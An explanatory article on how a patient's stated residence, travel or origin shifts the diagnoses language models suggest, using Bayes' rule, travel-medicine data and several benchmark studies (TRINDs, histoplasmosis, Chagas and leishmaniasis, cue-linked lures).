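# How a Patient's Stated Location Changes the Diagnoses That Language Models Suggest

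## How a patient's location should change a diagnosis

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest diagnoses from a description of a patient. Adding or changing a location in that description can change the suggestions. Some of this change is medically right, because many infections are common in some regions and almost absent in others. It is difficult to determine how much the suggestions should change, and for which patients.

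When an adult comes home from Africa with a fever and no other distinctive symptom, the likely diagnosis depends on which country they visited. Malaria is the most likely cause after a trip to Ghana, but after a trip to Botswana it is unlikely, and African tick bite fever, a bacterial infection, comes first. Mendelson, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, analysed the records of 16,893 ill travellers from GeoSentinel, an international network of travel and tropical medicine clinics. Malaria accounted for 69% of the feverish illnesses that people brought back from Western Africa and for 2% of those from Southern Africa, where tick bite fever accounted for 47%. The records end in 2011, but Huits, Hamer and Libman (2026), in *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler*, a chapter of the US government's handbook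 on travel medicine, still list tick-borne rickettsial infection, the group that includes tick bite fever, as the main cause of fever in southern Africa.

The place has to be fairly exact for this to work. Many health workers as well as travellers assume that malaria risk is uniform across Africa, which Mendelson and colleagues call a misconception. A country's name can be too coarse as well. Malaria is endemic in the north-east of South Africa but not in Cape Town, as Huits and colleagues point out. (Endemic means constantly present in a given area or population, according to CDC's *Epidemiology Glossary*, from the main US public health agency.)

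### The arithmetic

A doctor who sees the feverish traveller draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. Researchers test both doctors and models on this skill with vignettes, which are short written cases. The writers usually mark one diagnosis as correct.

The base rate of a disease is how common it is in the group the patient belongs to, before anyone considers the symptoms. The pretest probability is the chance that this particular patient has the disease, before the doctor takes a given finding or test result into account. When a patient first walks in, the two are about the same. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for practising clinicians, gives the example of south India, where about 2.5% of people over 40 have the eye disease primary open-angle glaucoma, so anyone of that age who enters a general eye clinic there starts with a pretest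 probability of about 2.5%. The two can differ once the doctor begins asking questions. Balayla (2024) objects in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* that prevalence groups together people whose individual risks differ. For example, two tourists on the same tour of Ghana have the same base rate for malaria, but if one took malaria tablets every day and the other took none, their pretest probabilities are different.

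The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Balayla argues that symptoms and details of the history work just as laboratory tests do, each with its own ability to distinguish people who have the disease from people who don't, so the same arithmetic applies to a written vignette.

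Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the finding. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a paper for clinicians, sets it out in terms of odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds come from the pretest probability, and the posterior odds convert back to the probability after the finding is known.

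Suppose malaria causes 20% of fevers in place A and 0.1% in place B, and a patient in each place has the same findings, with a combined likelihood ratio of 5. In place A, the odds of malaria rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of about 56%. In place B, they rise from roughly 0.001 to 0.005, or about 0.5%. Malaria is therefore the most likely diagnosis for the first patient but very unlikely for the second, despite their identical symptoms. If both patients instead have a finding with a likelihood ratio of 500, the probabilities are about 99% in place A and 33% in place B.

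| Likelihood ratio of the findings | Malaria in place A | Malaria in place B | How many times likelier in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.5% | about 110 |
| 500 | 99% | 33% | 3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 1.1 |

Place generally matters most when the symptoms are vague and least when a finding is distinctive, but the gap between the places in percentage points does not shrink steadily as findings get stronger. It is wider at a ratio of 500 than at 5. A strong finding makes a rare disease plausible in place B, but only an extremely strong one, such as parasites visible in the blood, makes the place almost irrelevant. Malaria's odds are about 250 times higher in A in every row of the table, but that factor makes little difference to the probabilities when both are close to 100%.

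Likelihood ratios of around 5 are realistic for malaria, but most symptoms have much lower ones. *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 253 people who came to a Belgian hospital ill after a stay in a malaria-endemic country. Forty of them (16%) had malaria. A low platelet count had a likelihood ratio of 6.03, and raised bilirubin, a sign of jaundice, had one of 4.01. The ratio was only 1.34 for headache and 1.05 for fever. Fever's ratio was low partly because 94% of the whole group had a fever, and a likelihood ratio depends on the comparison group. Respiratory symptoms made malaria less likely, with a ratio of 0.34. For a patient in this group, respiratory symptoms lower the probability of malaria from 16% to about 6%, and a low platelet count raises it to about 53%.

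The diagnosis therefore depends mostly on where the patient has travelled when a vignette mentions only fever, headache and aching muscles, and less so when it includes blood results. Multiplying several ratios together is safe only if the findings occur independently within each group. Low platelets and raised bilirubin may well occur together in severe malaria, and counting both in full would then overstate the evidence for it.

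### Residence, travel, birth and language

People catch infections through exposure, and "location" is a loose word for several facts that bear on exposure to very different degrees.

A patient's current residence can inform a diagnosis when a disease is endemic there. Valley fever, or coccidioidomycosis, is a fungal infection that people get by inhaling spores in parts of the south-western United States and Latin America. Valdivia, Nix and colleagues (2006), in *Coccidioidomycosis as a Common Cause of Community-acquired Pneumonia*, tested 55 adults in Tucson, Arizona, who had symptoms of pneumonia, and found valley fever in 16 of them (29%). The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 44%, but newer estimates fall within that range. Hayes and Ampel (2026), in *Implementation of a Quality Improvement Model for Evaluation of Community-acquired Pneumonia Management*,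 give a figure of about 25% for the endemic region, and Carpenter, Rangan and colleagues (2025), in *Community-acquired pneumonia work-up in areas where coccidioidomycosis is endemic*, cite an expert estimate of 30% for southern Arizona.

Symptoms did little to distinguish the Tucson patients with valley fever from the others. Fever was present in 56% of the patients with valley fever and 49% of the others. Only muscle pain clearly separated the groups, at 69% against 23%, a likelihood ratio of about 3. Valdivia and colleagues concluded that no symptom or combination of symptoms could guide the first diagnosis without a laboratory test. A model that moves valley fever up its list on learning that a coughing patient lives in Tucson is doing what a good local doctor should. Local doctors do not always do this. Hayes and Ampel found that 56% of 225 adults admitted to a Tucson hospital with pneumonia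 in the winter and spring of 2024–25 had a blood test for the fungus.

Even for valley fever, an address is an imperfect guide to exposure. Patients who had lived in the endemic area for less than ten years had about four times the odds of valley fever that longer-term residents had, possibly because many longer-term residents were immune from an earlier infection. An address also doesn't show that a patient who lives in Boston spent last month in Arizona. Valdivia and colleagues expect recent visitors with pneumonia to have a similarly high risk, and recommend that doctors take a travel history at the first visit.

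Recent travel is of little use in diagnosis without dates, so a vignette that gives only the country leaves out important information. The incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, limits how long after a trip an illness can be explained by it. According to Huits and colleagues, dengue begins 3 to 14 days after infection, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola rarely take more than 21 days. The most dangerous malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, usually takes 6 to 30 days, and 98% of cases begin within three months of travel. With *Plasmodium vivax*, another malaria parasite, about half of patients fall ill more than a month after the trip ends. A fever that starts five weeks after a return from West Africa is therefore very unlikely to be dengue or Ebola caught on the trip, but it could well be malaria.

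The traveller's activities there also matter. Travellers can catch schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection, by swimming in fresh water. Business travellers who stay in city hotels are exposed to fewer hazards than backpackers. In the Belgian study, all 40 malaria patients had either taken no preventive tablets or not taken them as prescribed.

Country of birth is weaker evidence for an acute fever, at least in someone who has not been back for years. But it is relevant to persistent infections such as tuberculosis and strongyloidiasis, an intestinal worm infection, which can both appear years after exposure. Mendelson and colleagues caution that birth or earlier travel in an endemic country might explain some of the strongyloidiasis they recorded in returning travellers. Birthplace is also a clue to the kind of trip a person is likely to take. People visiting friends and relatives made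 up 47% of the malaria cases in the GeoSentinel data. Huits and colleagues attribute this group's higher risk to their trips, which tend to involve longer stays, more remote destinations, more contact with contaminated food and water, and less medical advice before departure.

Ethnicity and language are evidence about a patient's exposure only because they correlate with birthplace and travel across a population. That correlation gives a doctor a reason to ask where a patient has been, but it doesn't establish the answer. In one case in *MedQA-MM* (2026), the statement that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter was enough on its own to change a model's diagnosis from the right liver infection to a wrong one. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model that inferred the country a question came from based on its language, which fails for immigrants, expatriates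 and tourists.

### What a location swap can show

A location cue is any detail in a prompt that states or implies where a patient lives, comes from or has been. The cleanest way to measure its effect is a location swap, in which the researcher changes only the stated place in a vignette. For instance, *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original places in its vignettes with San Francisco. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a careful experimenter runs each version several times. A consistent difference between the versions then comes from the place.

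That difference may or may not be a mistake. If a patient with a vague fever has not travelled, a model is right to drop malaria from the top of the list when the location changes from Accra to Oslo, but it is wrong to do so if the vignette also reports malaria parasites in the blood. Keeping the same answer is right when the finding is close to conclusive, or when the illness is an infection such as influenza, which occurs worldwide and may be the best explanation in both cities. It is wrong when the symptoms are vague and the base rates differ two-hundredfold, as in the illustration above. Even a change in the right direction can be too large or too small, and detecting this requires a comparison with real disease frequencies.

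Changing a patient's location can also make the answer key wrong. When a vignette about malaria in Ghana is reset in San Francisco, malaria usually remains marked as the correct answer. If it is no longer the most probable diagnosis, a model that rightly changes its answer loses a point. Other details may also stop making sense, for example if the patient still swims in a lake where a tropical parasite lives. A human expert would probably assume that the patient had traveled and the vignette didn't mention it.

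Medical imaging has a similar problem, because models can learn to tell from an X-ray which hospital took it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a hospital or scanner may correlate both with meaningless artefacts and with genuine differences in how common or severe a disease is. Forcing a model to ignore the source can therefore stop it relying on artefacts, discard useful information, or do both. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that a well-calibrated model must learn different starting probabilities for groups with different rates of a disease. The same reasoning applies to written cases, so a model whose answers never changed with the patient's location would be worse at diagnosis.

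### The base-rate shortcut and base-rate neglect

The failure to look for is a base-rate shortcut, rather than sensitivity to place in general. A model uses this shortcut when it relies on what is associated with a place and gives too little weight to the symptoms or the patient's actual exposure. An example is answering "malaria" whenever a patient has "returned from Nigeria", whatever else the vignette contains.

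A base-rate shortcut is easily confused with base-rate neglect, a well-known human error that is its opposite. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates base-rate neglect with breast screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those with a positive result have the disease. In odds form, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the prior odds are 1 to 99. People who neglect the base rate focus on the test result and ignore the prior odds, whereas a model that takes a base-rate shortcut focuses on the patient's location and ignores the likelihood ratio of the findings.

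The two errors can still occur together if a model relies on the association between a place and a disease. Medical writing often mentions Nigeria and malaria together, but that is weak evidence of what share of travellers from Nigeria with a cough and fever have malaria. A model that relies on the association may overestimate the starting probability of malaria, underestimate that of ordinary respiratory infections, and then ignore the cough, which was evidence against malaria in the Belgian patients. It may also count the trip twice, once in the starting probability and again as if it were a new symptom, although Bayes' rule allows it to be counted in only one of those places.

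### Two views of the same cue

One view in research on language models is that they need a patient's location. Asiedu and colleagues argue from tests on tropical and infectious diseases that location, together with symptoms and risk factors, helps a model reach the right diagnosis. Another view is that location leads models to give the symptoms too little weight. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar describe pairs of vignettes that differ by a single detail, such as a trip, an occupation or a family history. The detail suggests a plausible but less probable diagnosis, which they call a cue-linked lure. In their worked example, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle pain for five days. They mark an upper respiratory infection as the correct answer, even when they add that he came back from Nigeria about a week earlier, a detail that introduces malaria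 as the lure.

Asiedu's group used vignettes of tropical diseases, set in places where they are known to occur, to test whether models could name them. Nadkarni and Omar started with common illnesses and tested whether a vivid detail would lead models away from the correct diagnosis. A model that relied heavily on location could do well on the first set and badly on the second, so the two findings are compatible, but neither establishes how a model should treat a new patient.

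The disagreement is about four questions. When a patient's location changes, do models' answers shift in the same direction as real disease frequencies, and by the right amount? Which answer is right for a traveller with a fever, when the most likely illness is a short-lived viral infection but the one a doctor must not miss is malaria? What happens when nobody states a location and the model infers one from the patient's language or origin? Can instructions, or data on which diseases are circulating locally, help a model use location better?

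## The view that models need to be told the location

The argument for telling a model where the patient lives is that, without a stated location, its diagnoses rest on a hidden assumption about place. To rank malaria against influenza as the cause of a fever, a model needs starting probabilities, which most likely come from its training text. If that text contains far more about patients in Boston than in Luanda, the ranking will suit Boston. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* recommends that developers state the location in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, because the model will otherwise guess it from the language.

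Most of the experimental support comes from Asiedu and colleagues, a group mainly at Google. They suspected that models would do badly on infections common in poorer regions, which training data may cover thinly. They used their dataset, TRINDs (short for "tropical and infectious diseases"), to test Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest general model, and MedLM Medium, a Google model for health questions. The scores are outdated, since both models are several generations old by late 2026, but the experiment still matters because few others have tested how each piece of context in a vignette affects a model's diagnosis.

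### How TRINDs works

An earlier team wrote 106 questions from material that health authorities publish. Asiedu and colleagues kept 52 of them, covering 50 diseases. Each is a vignette about an invented patient, whom they call a persona. One persona is a 28-year-old man who lives in Uige, a province in northern Angola, and owns domestic animals. He has fever, severe headaches, irritability, fatigue, and aching muscles and joints. He has also developed a rash, seems confused and sleeps during the day, which is unusual for him. The correct answer is sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that tsetse flies spread.

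The researchers could remove parts of a persona separately. They divided the symptoms into general ones, such as the fever and headaches, and specific ones, such as the confusion and daytime sleeping. The other parts were the location, the risk factors (here, the animals) and the personal attributes (age and gender). The paper reports 16 combinations. Its examples show ten with the original location, from symptoms alone to the full persona, and six with a different city, which probably explains the total.

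The researchers gave the model each prompt five times. In the instructions, they told it that it was an expert in tropical and infectious diseases, gave it two solved examples and asked for a single diagnosis. A language model marked the answers, accepting near-equivalents such as "tapeworm" for taeniasis, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

They also used a language model to expand the 52 personas into 11,719 prompts with different patients, symptoms and styles of question. They told the model to set these variants only in places where the disease is common, so the location in nearly all of TRINDs is meant to be a clue to the right answer. But the generated places are unreliable. One of the paper's examples moves the sleeping-sickness patient to KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, where people do not normally catch the disease.

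### What the added context was worth

Gemini Ultra named the right disease for 61.5% of the original personas, and MedLM for 47.9%. Asiedu and colleagues cite a score of 91.1% for MedLM on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some of that gap is probably because exam questions offer a list of options and the personas did not. The Gemini Ultra results for different amounts of context are more useful here.

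| What the prompt contained | Gemini Ultra's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All symptoms, location and risk factors | highest, above 61.5% |
| Full persona (the same, plus age and gender) | 61.5% |
| All symptoms and nothing else | 46.8% |
| All symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% |
| General symptoms only, with location, risk factors, age and gender | 44.5% |

The full persona scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the symptoms alone, or about eight more correct diagnoses out of 52. Age and gender seem to have contributed nothing, and Asiedu and colleagues suggest that a tool could leave them out to protect privacy. The gain therefore seems to have come from location and risk factors, such as a patient's home province and the animals he keeps. The full persona adds both kinds of evidence at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

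In the last row of the table, Gemini Ultra was given all the context but only the general symptoms, and it did no better than it had with the complete symptoms and no context. Even when symptoms are vague, and location should matter most, knowing the location helps a model match the answer key only if the disease in the key is likely there. Malaria is far more common than sleeping sickness in northern Angola, so it is the better answer for a man from Uige with only fever, headaches and aches. A model that used the location well would therefore answer malaria and be marked wrong, because the answer key lists sleeping sickness.

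Location also helps little when the competing diseases occur in the same places. Gemini Ultra usually labelled hepatitis E as hepatitis A, as did many of the human experts who took the test. Both viruses cause jaundice and spread through contaminated water in many of the same countries.

With 52 personas, the scores are imprecise. If the personas were a random sample of such cases, the margin of error on 61.5% would be about 13 points either way. Running each prompt five times makes the model's answers steadier but doesn't add any patients. The comparison between full and partial personas is more precise because the same patients appear on both sides. Even so, rewriting the 52 personas in the first person, with the same information, raised Gemini Ultra's score to 68.7%, an increase half as large as the effect of the added context. On the expanded collection, the researchers found no significant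 difference between the two styles. They did not repeat the test of partial context on that collection.

*Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports the same pattern for a later model, Gemini 1.5, which did best when location and risk factors were added to the full set of symptoms. The model also scored significantly higher with the full persona than with symptoms alone. Gemini 1.5 is from 2024, and nobody appears to have published TRINDs results for a model released in 2025 or 2026.

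Newer models probably recognise more tropical diseases from their symptoms, so context would help less with personas that have distinctive findings. But even a more capable model can't recover information that the symptoms don't contain. For example, no combination of symptoms could reliably identify valley fever in the Tucson pneumonia patients described earlier.

The researchers also changed the patients' race and gender, and neither change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is some evidence that editing a personal detail does not always lower accuracy. With so few personas, though, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

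### What the human experts found useful

Seven doctors and public health researchers with experience of tropical disease wrote answers to the 52 full personas, then answered 153 multiple-choice questions. They could not look anything up. Each expert received $500 for about five hours of work. Asiedu and colleagues then kept the five highest scorers on each part.

On the written questions, Gemini Ultra scored significantly higher than the five experts' combined score and also did better than their majority answer. The experts did better only when the researchers counted a question as correct if any one of the five had got it right. On the multiple-choice questions, the model matched the experts' majority answer. So a score of 61.5% was not low compared with how people do, at least when they work from memory on diseases outside their speciality. The model and the experts made different mistakes.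 The model had trouble with avian influenza, which most of the experts recognised, but got giardiasis and river blindness right, which most of them missed.

The experts also rated symptoms as the most helpful information, followed by risk factors, then location, with age and gender last. This ranking broadly agrees with the model's results, as Asiedu and colleagues say, but it is weaker evidence because the experts saw the full persona every time and were giving their opinion of what helped. Nobody tested how many diagnoses they would have missed without the location.

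Ranking risk factors above location makes sense, because a location suggests what the patient may have been exposed to, while a risk factor often describes the exposure itself. Another TRINDs-style patient is a health worker from Vuhovi, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who has a fever and is bleeding. A relative of hers was recently hospitalized with similar symptoms. The correct diagnosis is Ebola. The relative's illness would be alarming in any city, and the location mainly suggests which infection the two might share.

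One expert questioned why the set included smallpox, which health authorities eradicated more than 40 years ago. A model that accounted for current disease frequencies would choose another diagnosis, perhaps mpox, and its answer would be wrong on TRINDs. The questions mostly test whether a model can match a description to a disease. That skill overlaps with estimating what a real patient probably has, but it isn't the same.

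### Moving the patients to San Francisco

Asiedu and colleagues replaced every location with San Francisco to test the effect of a wrong or unhelpful location. The man from Uige, for example, now lived in San Francisco but had the same rash, confusion and daytime sleeping, and in the full version he still owned domestic animals. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it named the original disease.

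Accuracy generally fell in every combination that included a location. The researchers show the falls in a chart but don't give percentages in the text. Accuracy fell least for the full persona and for the version with all the symptoms, the location and the risk factors. Gemini Ultra did worst when the new location came with symptoms and no other context, or when half of the symptoms were missing. The versions with half the symptoms included risk factors, so risk factors helped the model keep the original diagnosis only when all the symptoms were also given.

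The change affected the diagnosis of some diseases less than others, and Asiedu singles out rabies as a less sensitive one. Rabies has very distinctive late symptoms, such as a fear of water, and the vignette can mention an animal bite, so the diagnosis depends less on location.

Asiedu and colleagues take the swap as a warning about chatbots that detect a user's location automatically. A chatbot might treat San Francisco as the relevant location because the user is there now, although the user has just returned from a country where sleeping sickness is endemic. The location would be accurate but would lead the model away from the right diagnosis. This is a reason to give models a patient's travel history as well as an address, and to be wary of systems that fill in the location by themselves.

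### Whether the lower score was a mistake

Because the answer key stayed the same when the location changed, even a perfect diagnostician would have scored lower after the swap. Suppose that in the original location the disease in the answer key is as common as the best alternative explanation, but in San Francisco it is a thousand times rarer than the alternative. Suppose also that the symptoms multiply the odds of the disease over the alternative by 20, and that a strong risk factor, such as close contact with a known case, multiplies them by another 100. Bayes' rule then gives the odds in each location from these invented numbers.

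| Evidence in the vignette | Original location | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 20 to 1 in favour | 50 to 1 against |
| Symptoms and risk factor | 2,000 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 in favour |

When the patient's location is changed to San Francisco, a model should abandon the original diagnosis if the vignette lists only symptoms, but keep it if the vignette also includes the risk factor. Over a large set of personas, this would reduce accuracy after the swap, with the smallest drop where the vignette included risk factors. Asiedu and colleagues observed the same pattern, so at least some of the drop could be correct updating.

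A model that only added up associations between words and diseases would probably show a similar pattern, because mentioning San Francisco would remove one link to sleeping sickness and mentioning a risk factor would add another. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that Gemini Ultra was reasoning well. To distinguish reasoning from association, a researcher would need to look at which diseases the model suggested instead. For a feverish, confused man in San Francisco who has not travelled, meningitis or encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) would be a sensible suggestion, while an unrelated disease that is well known in California would be a poor one. The published analysis records only whether the model still suggested the original disease.

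Asking for a single diagnosis makes this harder to judge. If sleeping sickness slipped from first to second place, the model lost the point, just as it would if the disease had not been a candidate at all. The difference is large for a doctor, who might still ask about travel or order a blood test because of the second diagnosis. The experts recommended that TRINDs ask for a differential diagnosis.

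Using only one replacement city is another weakness. San Francisco isn't equally unlikely for all 50 diseases. HIV and giardiasis both occur there, so the move should change little for those patients. The city also has medical associations, especially with the early AIDS epidemic, that could influence a model's answers regardless of how rare the original disease is. A better design would have used several cities and included moves between two places where the disease is endemic. Those moves shouldn't change the diagnosis, so a drop in accuracy would be a reaction to the change of name.

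Another problem is that one of the two solved examples in the paper's sample prompt is the man from Uige, word for word, with the answer "sleeping sickness". When the researchers asked about him, the prompt already contained the answer. When they moved him to San Francisco, every other word still matched the example. His case shows how the location swap works but is poor evidence of its effect. The damage to the overall results is limited. Even if the other solved example, the health worker from Vuhovi, was also one of the 52 personas, the two patients account for less than 4 percentage points of any score, and the gain from context was nearly 15.

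Gemini Ultra was prompted to act as an expert in tropical and infectious diseases and given two African infections as examples. This probably encouraged it to suggest a tropical disease wherever the patient lived. In an ordinary conversation without those hints, changing the patient's location to San Francisco might have reduced the number of tropical diagnoses by more than it did. The experts did not answer the San Francisco versions, so there is no human result for comparison.

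TRINDs therefore supports the fairly modest claim that, on vignettes where a regional disease is the answer, giving the model the location and risk factors improves its chances of naming that disease. The swap shows that location affects the answer, but not that the effect is the right size. On other parts of the debate, Asiedu and colleagues found that a French translation lowered Gemini Ultra's score and that many solved examples in the prompt raised it.

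### Residence in a West Nile virus case

In at least one published case, models appear to have used a patient's residence as a doctor might. Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, tested 22 models on 60 common cases and 104 complex ones. They released the information in stages, with the patient's history and physical examination first and test results later. One complex case was an 81-year-old man who lived in a suburb and had a high fever and an altered mental state. He had West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread and which can infect the brain, especially in older people.

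Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 identified West Nile virus at the first stage, before any laboratory results. Their explanations included the man's age, his neurological symptoms, and the increased exposure to mosquitoes from living in a suburb. A smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, considered encephalitis but did not use the suburban detail, and Dinc and colleagues think this made it harder for the model to rank West Nile virus first.

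This is one case, and nobody ran it with the residence removed. A model's explanation is also an unreliable guide to what produced its answer, so o1 might have named West Nile virus without knowing that the patient lived in a suburb. Living in a suburb is weak evidence on its own, because roughly half of Americans do. Even if every American with the virus lived in one, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2. The region, the month and any local outbreak would be far more informative about the risk. Dinc and colleagues call for research on how models can account for geography, season and outbreaks.

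Claude 3 Opus did best when models had only the history and examination, naming the right diagnosis for 42.2% of the study's complex cases. By the last stage, after specialised tests and scans, the best score was 83.3%. A location can suggest which test to order, but much of the improvement came from having the results.

### Histoplasmosis, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis

A study of histoplasmosis suggests that stating a patient's location is not enough for models to reliably identify regional diseases. Histoplasmosis is a fungal infection caught by breathing in spores from soil, and it can be fatal in people with advanced HIV. In *Large language models and their performance for the diagnosis of histoplasmosis*, Nacher, Françoise and Adenis (2025) used 20 vignettes of patients with both HIV and histoplasmosis, half from published case reports and half from the researchers' own patients.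 The vignettes stated where the patients were, and the researchers asked each model for possible diagnoses.

Microsoft Copilot listed histoplasmosis in 18 of the 20 cases and an invasive fungal infection in one more. ChatGPT 3.5 listed histoplasmosis or a fungal infection in 15 cases, ChatGPT 4.0 in 14, and Gemini and DeepSeek in 3 each. All five models were given the same locations, so the large differences must come from something else, such as what the models had learned about the disease or how many possibilities they tended to list. When the same team tested ChatGPT 3.5 about a year earlier, it missed 16 of the 20.

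Nacher and colleagues then swapped locations in the opposite direction from TRINDs, moving every patient to Indianapolis, a well-known hotspot for histoplasmosis. They report that ChatGPT 4.0 revised its "hypothetical diagnoses with 16 of the 20 vignettes", while ChatGPT 3.5, DeepSeek and Gemini did not. The wording could mean that ChatGPT 4.0 changed its list for 16 patients, or that it now included histoplasmosis for 16 instead of 14.

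On the second reading, the improvement is only two cases. Copilot and ChatGPT 4.0 run on related models and differed by five cases on the original vignettes, so a change of two could easily be chance. On the first reading, the location had a wide effect on the lists, but it is unclear whether the lists got better.

The lack of change in the other models is also hard to interpret. The researchers work in French Guiana, and histoplasmosis is common in much of South and Central America, so many of their patients were presumably already in places where the disease is endemic. For those patients, changing the stated location to Indianapolis adds little information. Gemini's low score is more revealing, because it failed to list the disease for 17 patients and its answers still did not shift when the location was Indianapolis, a well-known hotspot. A stated location can't help much if the model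 does not connect the place with the disease.

Nacher and colleagues call ChatGPT's reasoning "Bayesian-like", but their experiment did not measure whether its probabilities changed by the right amount. Every patient had histoplasmosis, so a program that always answered "histoplasmosis" would have scored 20 out of 20. The researchers suggest adding patients with advanced HIV who do not have histoplasmosis, which would show how often the models wrongly suggest it.

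A Brazilian study produced similarly uneven results for two parasitic infections. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in mid-2024, each of which suggested five diagnoses for each of 24 real patients. Twelve had Chagas disease, which is spread by blood-sucking insects and can damage the heart years later. The other twelve had visceral leishmaniasis, which is spread by sandflies and causes long fevers and a swollen spleen. The case format included the patient's place of residence, and the hospital serves a region where both diseases are endemic.

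ChatGPT-4o included Chagas disease in its five suggestions for all 12 of those patients, nearly always in first place, and identified leishmaniasis in 10 or 11 of 12, depending on the prompt. The general-purpose models LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B identified each disease in 5 to 10 of the 12 patients who had it. Meditron-70B, a model with extra medical training, did so in only 2 or 3. MedLM also did worse than a general model on TRINDs. Asiedu and colleagues think the likely reason is the difference in size between their two models, while da Silva and colleagues suggest that medical training text may concentrate on English-language research and the diseases of richer countries.

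The researchers never removed or changed the place of residence, so the study cannot show that it helped. They tested whether describing the model as a male or a female doctor mattered, and found no significant difference. The prompt also described the doctor as a member of the Brazilian Society of Infectious Diseases with advanced training in neglected tropical diseases, a group that includes both infections in the study. Even without the place of residence, a model would have had strong hints about the country and the type of disease.

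da Silva and colleagues did check for one kind of error that the histoplasmosis study could not detect. Five infectious-disease specialists judged whether each suggestion was plausible for that patient. They accepted more than four of ChatGPT-4o's five suggestions on average, and fewer than two of Meditron's. ChatGPT-4o was therefore doing more than reciting a list of Brazilian infections. But all 24 patients had one of the two target diseases. People in the same region also develop ordinary heart failure and blood cancers, which can resemble Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, and the study did not test how often the models would mistake those patients' illnesses for the local infection.

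## The view that a stated place pulls models away from the symptoms

Nadkarni and Omar, at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether one detail can lead a model to give a patient with a common illness a less likely diagnosis, which the Brazilian study had not tested. In June 2026 they gave cases to 22 language models, and 47 clinicians answered some of them. The added detail misled the clinicians fairly often and the models most of the time. This is the best evidence that a stated place, or a similar detail, can outweigh the symptoms.

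### How the study worked

The researchers wrote 100 case families, each about a common reason for visiting a doctor's office or urgent-care clinic, such as a cough, chest pain, a headache or a rash. Each family has one version with a cue, such as a trip or a family history, and one without. Both versions offer the same four diagnoses: the correct one, a wrong one linked to the cue, and two other plausible conditions.

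The case of the 22-year-old man with a fever and cough, described earlier, comes from one of these families. Malaria is one of the four answer options even when the vignette leaves out his trip to Nigeria, though nothing in that version points to it. When the trip is included, the answer key still lists a respiratory infection, which some doctors might dispute.

Offering malaria as an option both times strengthens the design. If models chose it only because it was on the list, they would also choose it for the man who had not travelled. The researchers also put the options in four different orders, so a tendency to pick the first answer can't explain the results.

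Physicians on the team reviewed all the cases and revised or removed any in which the cue plausibly made the lure the correct answer. The lure was therefore meant to remain the less likely diagnosis even to a doctor who took the cue into account.

The clinicians were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in specialist training, 8 medical students and 2 people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 vignettes, half with a cue, drawn from 21 of the 100 families. Clinicians and models were both instructed to give the single most probable diagnosis. A doctor who would test the man for malaria as a precaution, but thought a respiratory infection more likely, should therefore have chosen the respiratory infection.

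### What the cue did to the answers

On the 21 families that both groups answered, the results were as follows.

| Who answered | Chose the lure, no cue | Chose the lure, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Without the cue, the models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians, and the three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were almost perfect, so the models could diagnose these patients from their symptoms. Adding the cue, a single sentence, lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 32 percentage points and the models' by about 78.

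Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did on average. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 53.6%, and Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, chose the lure every time. More capable models did not always choose it less often. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose the lure in 70% of its answers, while the company's much stronger GPT-5.4 did so in 92.5%.

In all 21 families, the models as a group chose the lure more often than the clinicians did, so a few badly written cases can't explain the gap. The medical students don't explain it either, since the clinicians' rate was 25.0% without them.

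Clinicians who chose the lure also recorded why. In 96 of 157 such answers, they said they had anchored on a detail of the case, and in 52 they said the lure seemed most probable. Only two answers were attempts to rule out a serious disease.

Nadkarni and Omar searched samples of the models' written explanations for certain kinds of wording. Adding the cue raised the share of confident wrong answers from 17% to 40% and lowered the share that mentioned disease prevalence from 40% to 29%. The searches were automatic, so the figures are rough. But a user could not reliably spot the mistake from the explanation or the stated confidence.

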